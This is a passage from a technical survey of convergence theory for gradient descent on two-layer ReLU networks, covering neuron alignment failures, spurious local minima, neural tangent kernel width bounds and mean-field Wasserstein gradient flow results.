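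One example of their data has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1, and a second input coordinate fixed at 1 as a bias. As in the three-point classification problem, the middle label is lower than the outer ones. Two neurons can fit the data exactly, for example σ(1.056x + 0.05) + σ(−1.056x + 0.05).

Training with a small λ goes through the following steps.

While all the weights are tiny, the errors are just the labels, and neuron j follows

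dw_j/dt = a_j D, da_j/dt = w_j · D,

where D is the sum of y_i x_i over the examples on which the neuron is active, divided by n. D depends on the neuron only through which examples activate it.

The direction of the neuron changes quickly, and its size slowly. Let u = w_j/a_j. As long as the set of active examples stays the same,

d(u · D)/dt = ‖D‖² − (u · D)².

This equation no longer contains the scale λ. As u turns toward D, u · D approaches its maximum ‖D‖, and the gap between them shrinks like e^(−2‖D‖t). The size of the neuron grows at most like e^(Mt), where M is the largest possible value of ‖D‖. In the example, M = 0.7, so weights that start at 10^−6 need at least about 20 units of time to reach size 1. By then the gap could have shrunk by a factor of about 10^12.

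In the example, neurons can align with only one direction. Any two of the three inputs have a positive inner product, so a neuron with a_j > 0 that is active on one point turns toward that input and becomes active on the others as well. Once it is active on all three, D = (0, 0.7), which points along the bias coordinate. Neurons that are inactive on all three points, which make up about 27 percent of all directions, are dead. Neurons with a_j < 0 stay small.

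The aligned neurons then grow together and act as a single neuron that is linear on the data. Their combined output converges to the least-squares line, which here is the constant 0.7. The errors are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3, and the loss is 0.09 instead of zero.

At this point no available neuron can lower the loss. A neuron with a negative output weight would reduce the output in the middle, where it is too high, but also at the outer points, where it is too low. Because the ReLU is convex, the second effect raises the loss at least as much as the first lowers it. A neuron with a positive output weight that is active on only one outer point would lower the loss. The network started with many such neurons, but they have all turned toward the common direction.

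Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens for every λ below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width. When the starting weights include the factor 1/√m, adding neurons does not help, even in the limit of infinitely many. Theorems that guarantee convergence to a global minimum in that limit assume a smooth activation or infinitely many data points. Boursier and Flammarion's theorem allows all six input coordinates and all three labels to vary within small intervals, so the result does not depend on a rare coincidence in the data.

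The alignment result is much more general, holding for the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, for the square and logistic losses, and for almost all data sets on which a certain function of the neuron's direction has no saddle points. The neurons either align with a small number of directions or die, in a time proportional to log(1/λ). This alignment is harmless on some data, such as nearly uncorrelated inputs.

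If some neurons start with |a_j| < ‖w_j‖, their output weights can change sign during alignment. This keeps enough directions available for gradient flow to reach zero loss on these three points. But in an experiment on a more complicated data set, a network that started this way ended up equivalent to one with five neurons, when eight were needed. With the leaky ReLU, neurons that are inactive on every point still move, some of them very slowly, so a wide enough network keeps a few neurons pointing in useful directions and fits the data. At a fixed width, the failure returns if λ is small enough.

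The end point can be a saddle or a spurious local minimum. If |a_j| > ‖w_j‖ for every neuron, no neuron can vanish, and the end point is a local minimum. If the two are equal, some neurons can shrink to zero. A small change to the weights of one of these neurons in the right direction lowers the loss, so the end point is then a saddle, although gradient flow still converges to it. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that such solutions may still predict well on new data, since they give the best fit possible with a single neuron.

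### Local minima with unlimited data

All these examples have finitely many data points, but spurious local minima also exist when training uses the whole distribution. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) consider standard Gaussian inputs and a teacher network of k neurons with orthogonal weight vectors of length 1. The student has the same form and minimizes the population square loss. All output weights in both networks are fixed at 1.

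Spurious local minima provably exist when the student and the teacher both have k neurons, for every k from 6 to 20. They also exist when the student has one extra neuron, for k = 8 and for k from 10 to 19. The result holds in any input dimension of at least k, and for nearly all randomly chosen teachers if the dimension is high enough.

The proof relies on a computer. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, and then showed that a true local minimum must lie nearby. Suppose that at the final weights the gradient has norm at most ε, the curvature is at least c > 0 in every direction, and the third derivative is at most K nearby. At distance t, the loss has then changed by at least

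−εt + ct²/2 − Kt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is positive at some small distance r in every direction, so the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its center. The ball inside the sphere must therefore contain a local minimum. The loss cannot change much within such a small ball, so this minimum has a positive loss and is not global. They checked the inequalities with software that guarantees its numerical precision, to rule out rounding errors.

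For k = 6, the ball has a radius of about 10^−7 and the loss is 0.025, compared with 3.9 for a network that outputs zero. Five neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron and together make up for part of the remaining one. The sixth neuron points partly away from that remaining teacher neuron.

Gradient descent often ends at spurious local minima. For each pair of widths, Safran and Shamir ran it from 1,000 random starts, in which each weight had variance 1/k. The table shows the share of runs that ended at a spurious local minimum.

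| Teacher neurons | Student of equal width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |

No spurious minima were found for teachers with fewer than six neurons. Adding one neuron helps less and less as the teacher grows, so the table does not show that adding two is enough for large teachers. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of the pattern. It describes several infinite families of symmetric spurious minima and proves that adding two neurons turns all of them into saddles. For one family, adding one neuron is enough. The proof does not rule out spurious minima outside those families.

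Extra width removes the obstacle here because no neuron is dead with Gaussian inputs, so an added neuron always receives some signal. Extra width does not remove the obstacle in the examples with zero biases and with early alignment.

### Stationary points from any start

Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, bound the smallest squared gradient norm over T steps, with no conditions on the width, the data or the starting weights. For a network with one hidden layer and both layers trained, the bound is a constant times 1/√T. For L layers of weights, the rate is 1/T^(1/L).

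The usual proof for gradient descent assumes that the gradient changes at a bounded rate. For neural networks this rate grows with the weights, so Mu and Klabjan bound it by a polynomial in their norm. For one hidden layer the polynomial has degree 2, and they choose the step size

η_t = 1 / (ρ (1 + √L_t)(1 + ‖θ_t‖ + ‖θ_t‖²)),

where L_t is the current loss, θ_t contains all the weights and ρ is a constant. With these steps the loss always falls, by at least η_t/4 times the squared gradient norm. Since the loss cannot become negative, the sum of all these decreases is at most the starting loss. This also limits how far the weights can travel, and ‖θ_t‖² grows at most like √T. The step sizes therefore shrink no faster than 1/√T, and the rate follows. If the weights stay bounded, a constant step size gives the faster rate 1/T.

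The constant ρ is about 410,000 for a network with 100 hidden neurons, the softplus activation log(1 + e^z) and the logistic loss, when the inputs have 100 coordinates, each of size at most 1. The step size therefore never exceeds about 2.4 millionths. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan kept the form of the rule but replaced ρ by a tuned constant.

The theorem does not establish convergence to a global minimum, and the gradient can be small far from one. For example, a single softplus neuron with weight w = −10, output weight 1 and one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, has a squared gradient with respect to w of about 2 × 10^−9, but its loss is almost ½, the loss of a dead ReLU neuron. The gradient can also approach zero while the weights grow without bound. Mu and Klabjan suspect that this happened in an experiment with a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, in which the loss leveled off while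 the weights kept growing for 1,000 epochs.

The theorem does not cover the ReLU or the leaky ReLU because, like the theorem of Cai and colleagues, it requires the activation's slope to change gradually, and the slopes of these two functions jump at zero. Near a kink, the gradient can change abruptly over a tiny step, so no step size guarantees a decrease in the loss.

Training can approach a kink. In the three-point classification problem, b converges to zero, where both neurons switch on or off at the middle point. A smoothed ReLU satisfies the condition, but for one hidden layer ρ grows like the sixth power of the fastest rate at which the slope changes. Halving a short smoothing interval therefore makes the allowed steps at least 64 times smaller, and the guarantee disappears as the interval shrinks to zero.

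## Very wide networks that stay near their starting weights

For arbitrary starting weights, Mu and Klabjan proved only that gradient descent approaches a stationary point. Much stronger guarantees exist for very wide networks whose starting weights are random and not too small. These networks can fit the training data while each neuron's weights change only slightly, and for changes that small the network behaves almost like a linear model.

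### The theorem

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved a guarantee of this kind in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√m) (a_1 σ(w_1 · x) + … + a_m σ(w_m · x)),

with the ReLU as σ. Each a_j is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed, and each coordinate of w_j starts as a standard Gaussian number. Apart from the activation, this is the network that Brutzkus and colleagues trained, but its neurons start with a length of about √d instead of at most 1/√m. Gradient descent trains the first layer on the square loss, summed rather than averaged over the examples. The inputs have length 1, no two of them are parallel, and the labels are bounded. The labels need not follow any pattern, so the theorem also covers random ones.

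The key object is an n × n kernel matrix K, which records how strongly an update on one example changes the output on another. Its entries are

K_ij = x_i · x_j (π − θ_ij)/(2π),

where θ_ij is the angle between x_i and x_j. The factor (π − θ_ij)/(2π) is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. This function of two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of the first layer. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of K, which is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

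If the width m is at least of order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³) and the step size η is at most of order λ/n², then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error after k steps is at most (1 − ηλ/2)^k times its starting value. This is called a linear rate because the logarithm of the bound decreases linearly with k. The required width does not depend on the target error.

The width and number of steps in these bounds are far larger than those used in practice. For 1,000 orthogonal inputs, λ is 0.5 and n⁶/λ⁴ is about 1.6 × 10^19 neurons. With η = λ/n², reducing the squared error by a factor of 100 takes up to 37 million steps.

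### Why each neuron stays close to its start

Let r_i = y_i − f(x_i) be the remaining error on example i, and r the vector of all n errors. The gradient of f(x_i) with respect to w_j is a_j x_i/√m if neuron j is active on x_i, and zero otherwise. Under gradient flow, the errors therefore follow

dr/dt = −K(t) r,

where K_ij(t) is x_i · x_j times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs at time t. If K(t) were constant, this would be an ordinary linear equation, and the errors would shrink exponentially. The proof shows that K(t) is almost constant.

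At the start, K(0) is an average over m random neurons. Once m exceeds about (n²/λ²) log(n/δ), its smallest eigenvalue is at least ¾λ.

As long as the smallest eigenvalue of K(t) stays above λ/2, ‖r‖² shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). Each neuron moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖r‖, so it travels a total distance of at most 2√(n/m) ‖r(0)‖/λ. The starting error ‖r(0)‖ is of order √n, so this bound is of order n/(λ√m) and shrinks as the number of neurons m grows.

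K(t) changes only when neurons switch on or off. If a neuron has moved by at most R, it can have switched between on and off for input x_i only if |w_j · x_i| was below R at the start. For Gaussian starting weights, this has probability at most 0.8R. The entries of K therefore change by at most 1.6R on average, and the whole matrix by about 1.6n²R. If R is a small enough multiple of λ/n², the smallest eigenvalue stays at least λ/2.

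These estimates depend on each other, so the proof combines them by contradiction. Suppose that some neuron is the first to travel the distance R. All the estimates hold until then, so it has traveled at most about n/(λ√m). When m is larger than about n⁶/λ⁴, this is less than R, which is a contradiction, so no neuron ever travels that far.

Each step of gradient descent makes progress of about ηλ‖r‖² but adds an error of up to η²n²‖r‖², so the step size must be small enough to keep the error below the progress. Du and colleagues also extend the gradient flow result to training both layers, though the required width grows by a factor of log(m/δ).

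### Two inputs, far apart and close together

For two inputs of length 1 separated by an angle θ, K has diagonal entries ½ and off-diagonal entries h = (π − θ) cos θ/(2π), so its eigenvalues are ½ + h and ½ − h.

Orthogonal inputs have h = 0 and λ = 0.5. At an angle of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, h is 0.482 and λ is about 0.018. The required width grows like 1/λ⁴, so it is about 550,000 times larger than for orthogonal inputs. For small angles λ is close to θ/(2π), and each halving of the angle multiplies the width by almost 16. When the two inputs coincide, λ must be 0 because no function can fit two different labels at one point.

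Training speed also depends on the labels. In the limit of infinite width, the average of the two errors shrinks at rate ½ + h and their difference at rate ½ − h. When the inputs are 0.1 radians apart, two equal errors fall to a tenth of their size in 2.3 units of time, while two opposite errors need about 126. The theorem always uses the slower rate. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) shows that the standard bound fails to match observed training curves, and derives a tighter one from how the labels line up with the kernel.

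A leaky ReLU does not help here. Its kernel replaces the factor (π − θ)/(2π) with α + (1 − α)²(π − θ)/(2π). For inputs 0.1 radians apart, λ falls to 0.015 when α = 0.1 and to 0.007 when α = 0.5. The slope that gives inactive neurons a gradient also makes the network closer to linear, and a linear network separates close inputs less well.

For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) proves that, for a wide enough network, λ lies between about n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the range for n = 1,000 inputs is one millionth to one thousandth when d = 3, and about 0.76 to 0.87 when d = 101. Close pairs of inputs are therefore mainly a problem in low dimension.

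### How the required width fell

In *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, Razborov (2022) compared several width bounds for regression with more examples (n) than dimensions (d) and inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere. The smallest eigenvalue is then at least a constant, so the bounds depend only on n and d. Song and Yang reduced the required width from n⁶ to n⁴/d², and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reduced it to n⁴/d³. Razborov's own bound for training the first layer is the larger of n and (n/d)⁴.

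Razborov's proof relies on a more careful count of switching neurons. A network could leave the neighborhood of its starting weights if there were many switches in total, or if many switches were concentrated on a few inputs. Separate conditions on the width rule out these two cases.

*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) proves convergence when all layers are trained, without counting how many neurons switch on or off. The proof uses only the part of the kernel that comes from the output weights. This part depends on the hidden outputs σ(w_j · x_i), which change gradually even when a neuron switches. For a two-layer network with LeCun's random start, in which the w_j have coordinates of variance 1/d and the a_j have variance 1/m, a width of order n² is enough for global convergence.

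A width of exactly n is also enough, but only from specially chosen starting weights. The output weights start at zero, and the hidden weights start at a large multiple of any values for which the n × m matrix of hidden outputs has rank n. For example, with two orthogonal inputs labeled +1 and −1, two neurons with starting weights 33x_1 and 33x_2 meet all of Nguyen's conditions. The hidden weights then move by at most 1, about 3 percent of their length.

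The table gives the widths for 10,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, without constants and logarithms.

| Result | What trains | Width | n = 10,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | first layer | n⁶ | 10^24 |
| Song and Yang | first layer | n⁴/d² | 10^12 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | first layer | n⁴/d³ | 10^10 |
| Razborov | first layer | max(n, (n/d)⁴) | 10^8 |
| Nguyen | both layers, LeCun's start | n² | 10^8 |
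| Razborov | both layers, LeCun's start | max(n, n²/d) | 10^6 |
| Fewest neurons that can fit arbitrary labels | – | n/d | 100 |

The remaining gap arises because the proofs require the weights to stay near their starting values. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) cites a result of Montanari and Zhong that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least a constant when md log(md) exceeds n, which is a much smaller width than the proofs require and close to the last row of the table. Razborov's experiments on synthetic data suggest that gradient descent also converges at widths far below those in the theorems, possibly almost down to n/d. Dana and colleagues proved that logarithmic width is sufficient for nearly uncorrelated inputs, using an argument that does not require the weights to stay near their starting values.

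Classification is easier than regression because training doesn't have to remove every possible pattern of errors, including the one that shrinks most slowly, as it must to fit real-valued labels. It only has to find one small change to the weights that raises y_i f(x_i) on all examples at once. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) use this in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, with the logistic loss and the same network and starting weights as Du and colleagues.

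Suppose that a neuron with starting weights w moves by a vector v(w) of length at most 1. The kernel margin γ_K is the largest number for which some choice of v satisfies

y_i × (average over random w of v(w) · x_i, counting only the w active on x_i) ≥ γ_K for every i.

The tangent-kernel margin γ_K is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. If a linear rule with direction u separates the data with margin γ, then γ_K is at least γ/2, because every neuron can move along u and each input activates half of the neurons.

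Let B = √(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε). For any step size η ≤ 1, a width of 65,536 B²/γ_K⁸ is enough to keep the average training loss at or below ε over the first 32B²/(γ_K² ηε) steps. For fixed γ_K, this width grows only logarithmically with the number of examples n, but the constants are very large. For γ_K = 0.1, ε = δ = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the width is about 8 × 10^14. With a million examples, it is only 23 percent larger. If the labels are random, γ_K can be as small as order 1/√n, and the width then grows like n⁴ again.

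The proof resembles the perceptron argument for the logistic loss. The same average G of the logistic factors limits the size of each step, and its sum over all steps is at most 16B/γ_K² when η = 1. So each neuron's weight vector moves by at most 16B/(γ_K² √m). At the required width, this bound is γ_K²/16, or 0.0006 in the example. The argument also works for the leaky ReLU. It relies on the network being homogeneous in its first-layer weights, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) notes that deep networks lack this property.

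Ji and Telgarsky also bound the test error by roughly 2ε + 16B/(γ_K² √n), if the same margin assumption holds on the whole distribution. For γ_K = 0.1, the bound falls below 50 percent only with about two billion examples.

### Output scaling

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced the term "lazy training" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* for training in which the weights stay near their start. They trace this effect to the scale of the network's output, and width alone does not produce it.

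Let c be the factor in front of the sum over the m neurons. If every neuron moves a distance ρ in a useful direction, the output changes by about c × m × ρ. Fitting the labels requires a change of order 1, so ρ is about 1/(cm). With c = 1/√m, as in the theorem of Du and colleagues, each neuron moves by about 1/√m, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. With c = 1/m, each neuron moves a distance of order 1 however many there are, and the infinite-width limit is the mean-field regime.

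More generally, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy when

‖f − y‖ × ‖f″‖ / ‖f′‖²

is much smaller than 1 at the start, where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights. The expression compares how far the outputs must move with how quickly the gradient changes along the way. Multiplying the network by a large constant makes the ratio small, provided that the starting output remains moderate. Larger starting weights have the same effect if both layers train. One can keep the output at zero by starting the neurons in pairs with equal w_j and opposite a_j.

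Their theorems assume smooth models, but they also tested the idea on ReLU networks. They trained a student network with 50 neurons on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, labeled by a teacher network with three neurons. The test loss grew with the size of the starting weights until it leveled off at the loss of the linearized model. In a two-dimensional version, training reached almost zero loss from both small and large starting weights, but the neurons matched the teacher's directions only when the starting weights were small.

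### Why the start must be random and large

The proof uses the Gaussian start twice: to make K(0) positive, and to ensure that few neurons begin close to switching.

If every neuron is dead at the start, K(0) is the zero matrix and gradient descent never changes the weights. With random weights and many neurons this is extremely unlikely, since the probability that all m neurons are inactive on a given input is 2^−m. K(0) can also be singular when neurons are active, as happens on the six one-dimensional points of Holzmüller and Steinwart. If all biases start at zero, this 6 × 6 matrix has rank at most four (a slope and an intercept on each side of zero), so its smallest eigenvalue is zero at every width. If the biases also started as Gaussian random numbers, the smallest eigenvalue would be positive in the limit of infinite width.

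If all the starting weights are multiplied by a factor s < 1, the same movement R switches about 1/s times as many neurons, and the width that the proof requires grows like 1/s². For starting weights of typical size 0.01 instead of 1, the proof would require 10,000 times as many neurons. At a small enough scale, the network can fail to fit the data, as on the three points of Boursier and Flammarion. No two of those inputs are parallel, so a sufficiently wide network with the starting weights of Du and colleagues does fit them.

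Increasing the scale further does not reduce the required width unless the starting outputs cancel, because larger outputs also mean larger errors to correct.

### Kernel predictions and the tests of feature learning

Lazy networks fail the direct test for feature learning. At the width the theorem requires, a neuron's weight vector starts with length about √d and moves by at most a small multiple of λ/n². For 1,000 orthogonal inputs, that movement is less than a millionth of the starting length, so the neuron keeps almost exactly its random initial direction.

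They cannot pass the test of beating fixed features either, because in the limit they are a fixed-feature method. Let k(x) be the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the n training inputs, and let f_0 be the network at the start. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network's prediction is

f_0(x) + k(x) · K⁻¹(y − f_0(training inputs)),

which one can compute without training anything. For two orthogonal inputs with label 1 and f_0 = 0, the prediction halfway between them on the unit circle is 1.06. The linear function that fits both points predicts 1.41, so the kernel method is not simply a linear rule on the inputs, but its features do not depend on the labels.

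Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* that sufficiently wide ReLU networks can still learn well in this setting, reaching the best possible error rates for the classes of targets usually considered in kernel theory. The proof works by showing that the network stays close to the kernel method, so it does not establish any advantage over that method. On other targets, such as certain versions of XOR, fixed kernels need more data than networks whose neurons move.

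Lazy training also did worse in experiments on images. Chizat and colleagues trained wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the VGG-11 architecture reached a test accuracy of 89.7 percent, compared with 61.7 percent when they forced it into lazy training. Linear methods with fixed random features reached 84.2 percent.

### How sharp is the division?

Networks of finite width can be more or less lazy. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attributes the lazy regime to the starting scale, the learning rate and the width together. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites evidence that the relative scale of the layers and the effective rank of the starting weights also matter. *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) cites work arguing that finite networks can learn features because they deviate from the infinite-width limit.

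St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) question the division more directly in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a word-prediction task, using the scaling that leads to lazy training, and measured how far the last hidden layer's outputs moved. At a width of 10,000, no single neuron's output changed by more than about 0.1 on average, but the change in the whole layer had norm 4.9. At a width of 30,000, the figures were 0.14 and 10.6. They also argue that the inner product between two inputs' hidden representations changes during training even in the infinite-width limit, and conclude that the split between lazy training and feature learning "may be overly simplistic".

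Their argument requires at least two hidden layers. With one, they accept the earlier finding that the features remain random and fixed. A rough calculation for one hidden layer also shows why the total change can be misleading. If each of m neurons changes its output by about 1/√m, the change in the layer's output has norm about 1 at every width. For an input of length 1, the output itself has norm √(m/2), or about 71 with 10,000 neurons, so the change becomes a smaller fraction of the output as the network gets wider.

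## Infinitely wide networks whose weights move far

In the mean-field regime, where the sum over neurons is scaled by 1/m instead of 1/√m, the linear approximation behind lazy training no longer works. Proofs instead use the fact that the output is exactly linear in the distribution of the neurons' weights.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

The network is now

f(x) = (1/m) (a_1 σ(w_1 · x) + … + a_m σ(w_m · x)).

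Since f is an average, it depends only on which weight pairs (a, w) occur and in what proportions. So a probability distribution ρ over weight pairs determines f, and f(x) is the average of a σ(w · x) over ρ. For a network with m neurons, ρ gives each neuron's pair probability 1/m. With infinitely many neurons, ρ can spread continuously over the whole space of weights.

If half the neurons come from one distribution and half from another, the network's output is the average of the outputs the two distributions would give separately. The loss is convex in the output, so it is also convex in the weight distribution ρ. Swapping neurons no longer makes the loss non-convex, because (v_1, v_2) and (v_2, v_1) give the same distribution.

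Gradient flow can still stall, because it does not mix distributions. It moves each neuron along a continuous path. Let P(w) be the average over the data of r(x) σ(w · x), where r(x) is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If time runs m times faster, to offset the factor 1/m, every neuron follows

da/dt = P(w), dw/dt = a ∇P(w).

Adding a small proportion ε of new neurons with weights (a, w) changes the loss by about −ε a P(w). If P(w) is not zero for some w, new neurons at that w with the right sign of a would lower the loss. If P is zero for every w, no small addition lowers the loss, so by convexity no other distribution has a lower loss. So ρ is a global minimum exactly when P is zero everywhere. A stationary point only needs P(w) and a ∇P(w) to be zero at the weights the neurons already have. Neurons cannot appear at a distant w where they would lower the loss.

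Mathematicians call this motion a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of neurons is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the neurons can travel to turn one into the other.

### A start that leaves out a direction

Suppose the input x is a standard Gaussian number, the target is |x|, the network f has ReLU neurons without offsets, and the loss is ½(f(x) − |x|)². Neurons with input weight w > 0 can fit only the right half of the target, and neurons with w < 0 can fit only the left half.

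If every neuron starts at w = 1 and a = 0, gradient flow fits the right half and the loss falls from ½ to ¼. The loss then stays at ¼, however many neurons the network has, because the output is still zero on the left. At this point P(w) = |w|/2 for negative w, so a neuron with w < 0 and a > 0 would lower the loss, but the network has none.

Suppose instead that one neuron in a thousand starts at w = −1 and a = 0. These neurons grow until their weights have size about 32, which is large enough for so few of them to fit the left half. The slope there comes within one percent of its target after about 12.9 units of time, compared with 6.3 if half of the neurons start on each side. The fraction of neurons that start on the left hardly matters, as long as it isn't zero.

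In one dimension, ten neurons with random signs fail to cover both directions with probability 0.2 percent. In d dimensions, a network needs at least 2^d neurons to have one within 30 degrees of every direction, which is about 10^30 neurons for d = 100.

### The theorem of Chizat and Bach

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that a start covering all directions avoids such dead ends, provided that the flow converges. Their theorem concerns models in which each neuron's contribution is differentiable in its weights and grows by a factor of c² when all its weights grow by c. It has two main conditions:

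- The starting distribution has bounded weights and separates a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, so that every continuous path between the two spheres meets weights that the distribution covers. A uniform distribution on a sphere between them satisfies this.
- The distribution converges in Wasserstein distance as time goes to infinity.

The limit is then a global minimum over all distributions. If a finite network starts from approximately this distribution, its loss also approaches the minimum as m and t go to infinity, and neither has to grow faster than the other.

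The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the limit is not optimal. Its P is then nonzero somewhere, so there is a region of directions in the space of pairs (a, w) where a P(w) ≥ c (a² + ‖w‖²) for some c > 0. Since P(w) is proportional to the length of w, w · ∇P(w) = P(w), and the equations for the flow give

d/dt (a² + ‖w‖²) = 4a P(w) ≥ 4c (a² + ‖w‖²).

A neuron in the region stays there, because the flow turns each neuron toward larger values of the product a P(w) and so pushes neurons inward at the region's boundary. It therefore grows exponentially. This argument holds for the actual flow late in training, when P is close to its limit.

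The region also contains some neurons at that late time, because the starting distribution covered all directions and a continuous flow can thin out a region but cannot empty it in finite time. A positive fraction of the neurons therefore grows without bound, which contradicts convergence. In the example with the target |x|, the one neuron in a thousand grows to fit the left half in this way.

The inward push requires the gradient of a P(w) along the sphere of directions to be nonzero on the boundary of the region. Chizat and Bach assume that one can always choose such a region. They consider this assumption a technicality because the known exceptions are artificial.

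The assumption that the distribution of weights converges is more serious. Wojtowytsch (introduced below) gives an example of how it could fail without any change in the output. A fraction 1/k of the neurons have weights of size √k, and the rest have weights of zero. As k grows, almost all neurons are at zero, but the output stays the same because the larger weights offset the smaller fraction of nonzero neurons. The Wasserstein distance to a network of zeros does not shrink, so the distribution does not converge in that distance. With the logistic loss and perfectly predictable labels, the weights must grow forever, so the theorem's assumption fails even when training succeeds. Chizat and Bach also prove a version that needs only a certain projection of the distribution to converge, but they could not rule out flows that never converge.

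### The kink of the ReLU

This theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, because a ReLU neuron's output is not differentiable in its weights. Chizat and Bach avoided this problem by writing each first-layer weight as θ|θ|, training θ, and fixing the output signs at +1 and −1. The resulting networks can represent the same functions but train differently, because each first-layer weight moves at a speed proportional to its size and so can never change sign.

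*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) treats the usual weights for both the ReLU and the leaky ReLU. The main difficulty is near w = 0, where the flow is not continuous because neurons with almost the same weights can separate immediately. For example, if the target is |x| and a = 1, a neuron with w = 0.000001 initially moves right at speed ½, while one with w = −0.000001 moves left at the same speed.

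The conservation law for a_j² − ‖w_j‖² solves this problem. If every neuron starts with |a_j| ≤ ‖w_j‖, this remains true throughout training. A neuron with a tiny w_j then also has a tiny a_j, so w_j moves slowly, because its speed is proportional to |a_j|. Dana and colleagues assume the opposite inequality. The mean-field theorem allows, for example, w_j drawn uniformly from the unit sphere and a_j drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. Standard Gaussian first-layer weights, whose length is about √d, also work with high probability if the a_j are clearly smaller than √d.

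Wojtowytsch also weakened the convergence assumption, so that only the function P must converge, not the distribution of the weights. P always approaches a limit along some sequence of times, but different sequences might give different limits. The theorem states that if the starting weights cover all directions allowed by |a| ≤ ‖w‖, the loss tends to the lowest value any function can achieve if and only if P has a single limit. That limit is then zero.

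The proof bounds how fast the weights can grow. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the neurons' mean squared speed, so the integral of the mean squared speed over time is at most the starting loss L(0). The root-mean-square distance that neurons travel by time t is therefore at most √(L(0) t), and the mean squared size of the weights grows at most linearly in t. If P had a nonzero limit, the mean squared size would grow exponentially, which contradicts this bound.

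The data must meet stricter conditions than in most other theorems about ReLU networks. The inputs cannot concentrate near any hyperplane, which excludes every finite training set. A mixture of Gaussian clusters is allowed if the loss has a bounded slope, while the square loss requires bounded inputs and labels. The logistic loss requires some randomness in the label at every input. The proof also requires a condition on the gradient of P similar to that of Chizat and Bach. Wojtowytsch proved this condition for d = 2, but it may fail for d ≥ 8.

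The theorem does not rule out the three-point failure of Boursier and Flammarion. With a finite data set, a neuron's velocity jumps when the neuron switches on for an example. Every neuron in a range of directions can then leave that range in finite time, as the neurons active on only one outer point do in the three-point example. Boursier and Flammarion's starting weights also satisfy |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ instead of the reverse.

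### Activations that are not homogeneous

Both proofs use the exact homogeneity of the neurons. In 2026, Petit and colleagues extended the argument to activations without it, such as the sigmoid, tanh, and smooth relatives of the ReLU (softplus, GELU and SiLU). The extension also covers several outputs and a layer of attention heads, which combine information from different words in language models.

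The key step uses an "escape region", a set of weights attached to a non-optimal distribution. Neurons that start in this region keep the product a·P(w) at or above some c > 0 for as long as the network stays close to that distribution. Since da/dt = P(w), a² then grows at a rate of at least 2c. If a fraction q of the neurons lies in the region, the average of a² over the network grows by at least 2cq per unit of time, and this linear growth is enough to prevent the network from converging to that distribution.

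Finding such regions takes a different construction for each type of activation. For bounded activations such as the sigmoid, the gradient fades as w grows, and Petit and colleagues had to correct a step in the 2018 proof. For activations that behave like a ReLU at large inputs, the region contains only large weights. This construction requires the inputs to have a density, so it excludes finite data sets. A third construction allows finite data sets but requires P² to have, at every distribution that is not optimal, a strict local maximum with nonzero curvature in every direction.

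The starting distribution must give positive probability to every open set of weights, a stronger condition than covering all directions. The distribution may be Gaussian, whereas Chizat and Bach required bounded starting weights. The activation's slope must change gradually, so the new results cover smoothed versions of the ReLU and leaky ReLU but not the exact functions.

Convergence in Wasserstein distance remains an assumption. For finite networks, Petit and colleagues show that for every ε there is a width beyond which gradient flow ends with a loss within ε of the infimum. The theorem gives no formula for that width.

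### How long a finite network follows the limit

To obtain such a formula, one must bound the gap between a network of m neurons and the infinite one. If the m neurons start as independent draws from the starting distribution, the mean squared difference between the two outputs is initially of order 1/m. During training, each neuron in the finite network feels slightly wrong errors r(x), drifts from the path it would take in the infinite network, and thereby changes the errors that the other neurons feel. The standard estimate, based on Grönwall's inequality, bounds the squared difference in outputs at time t by

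e^(Lt) × (a polynomial in d) / m,

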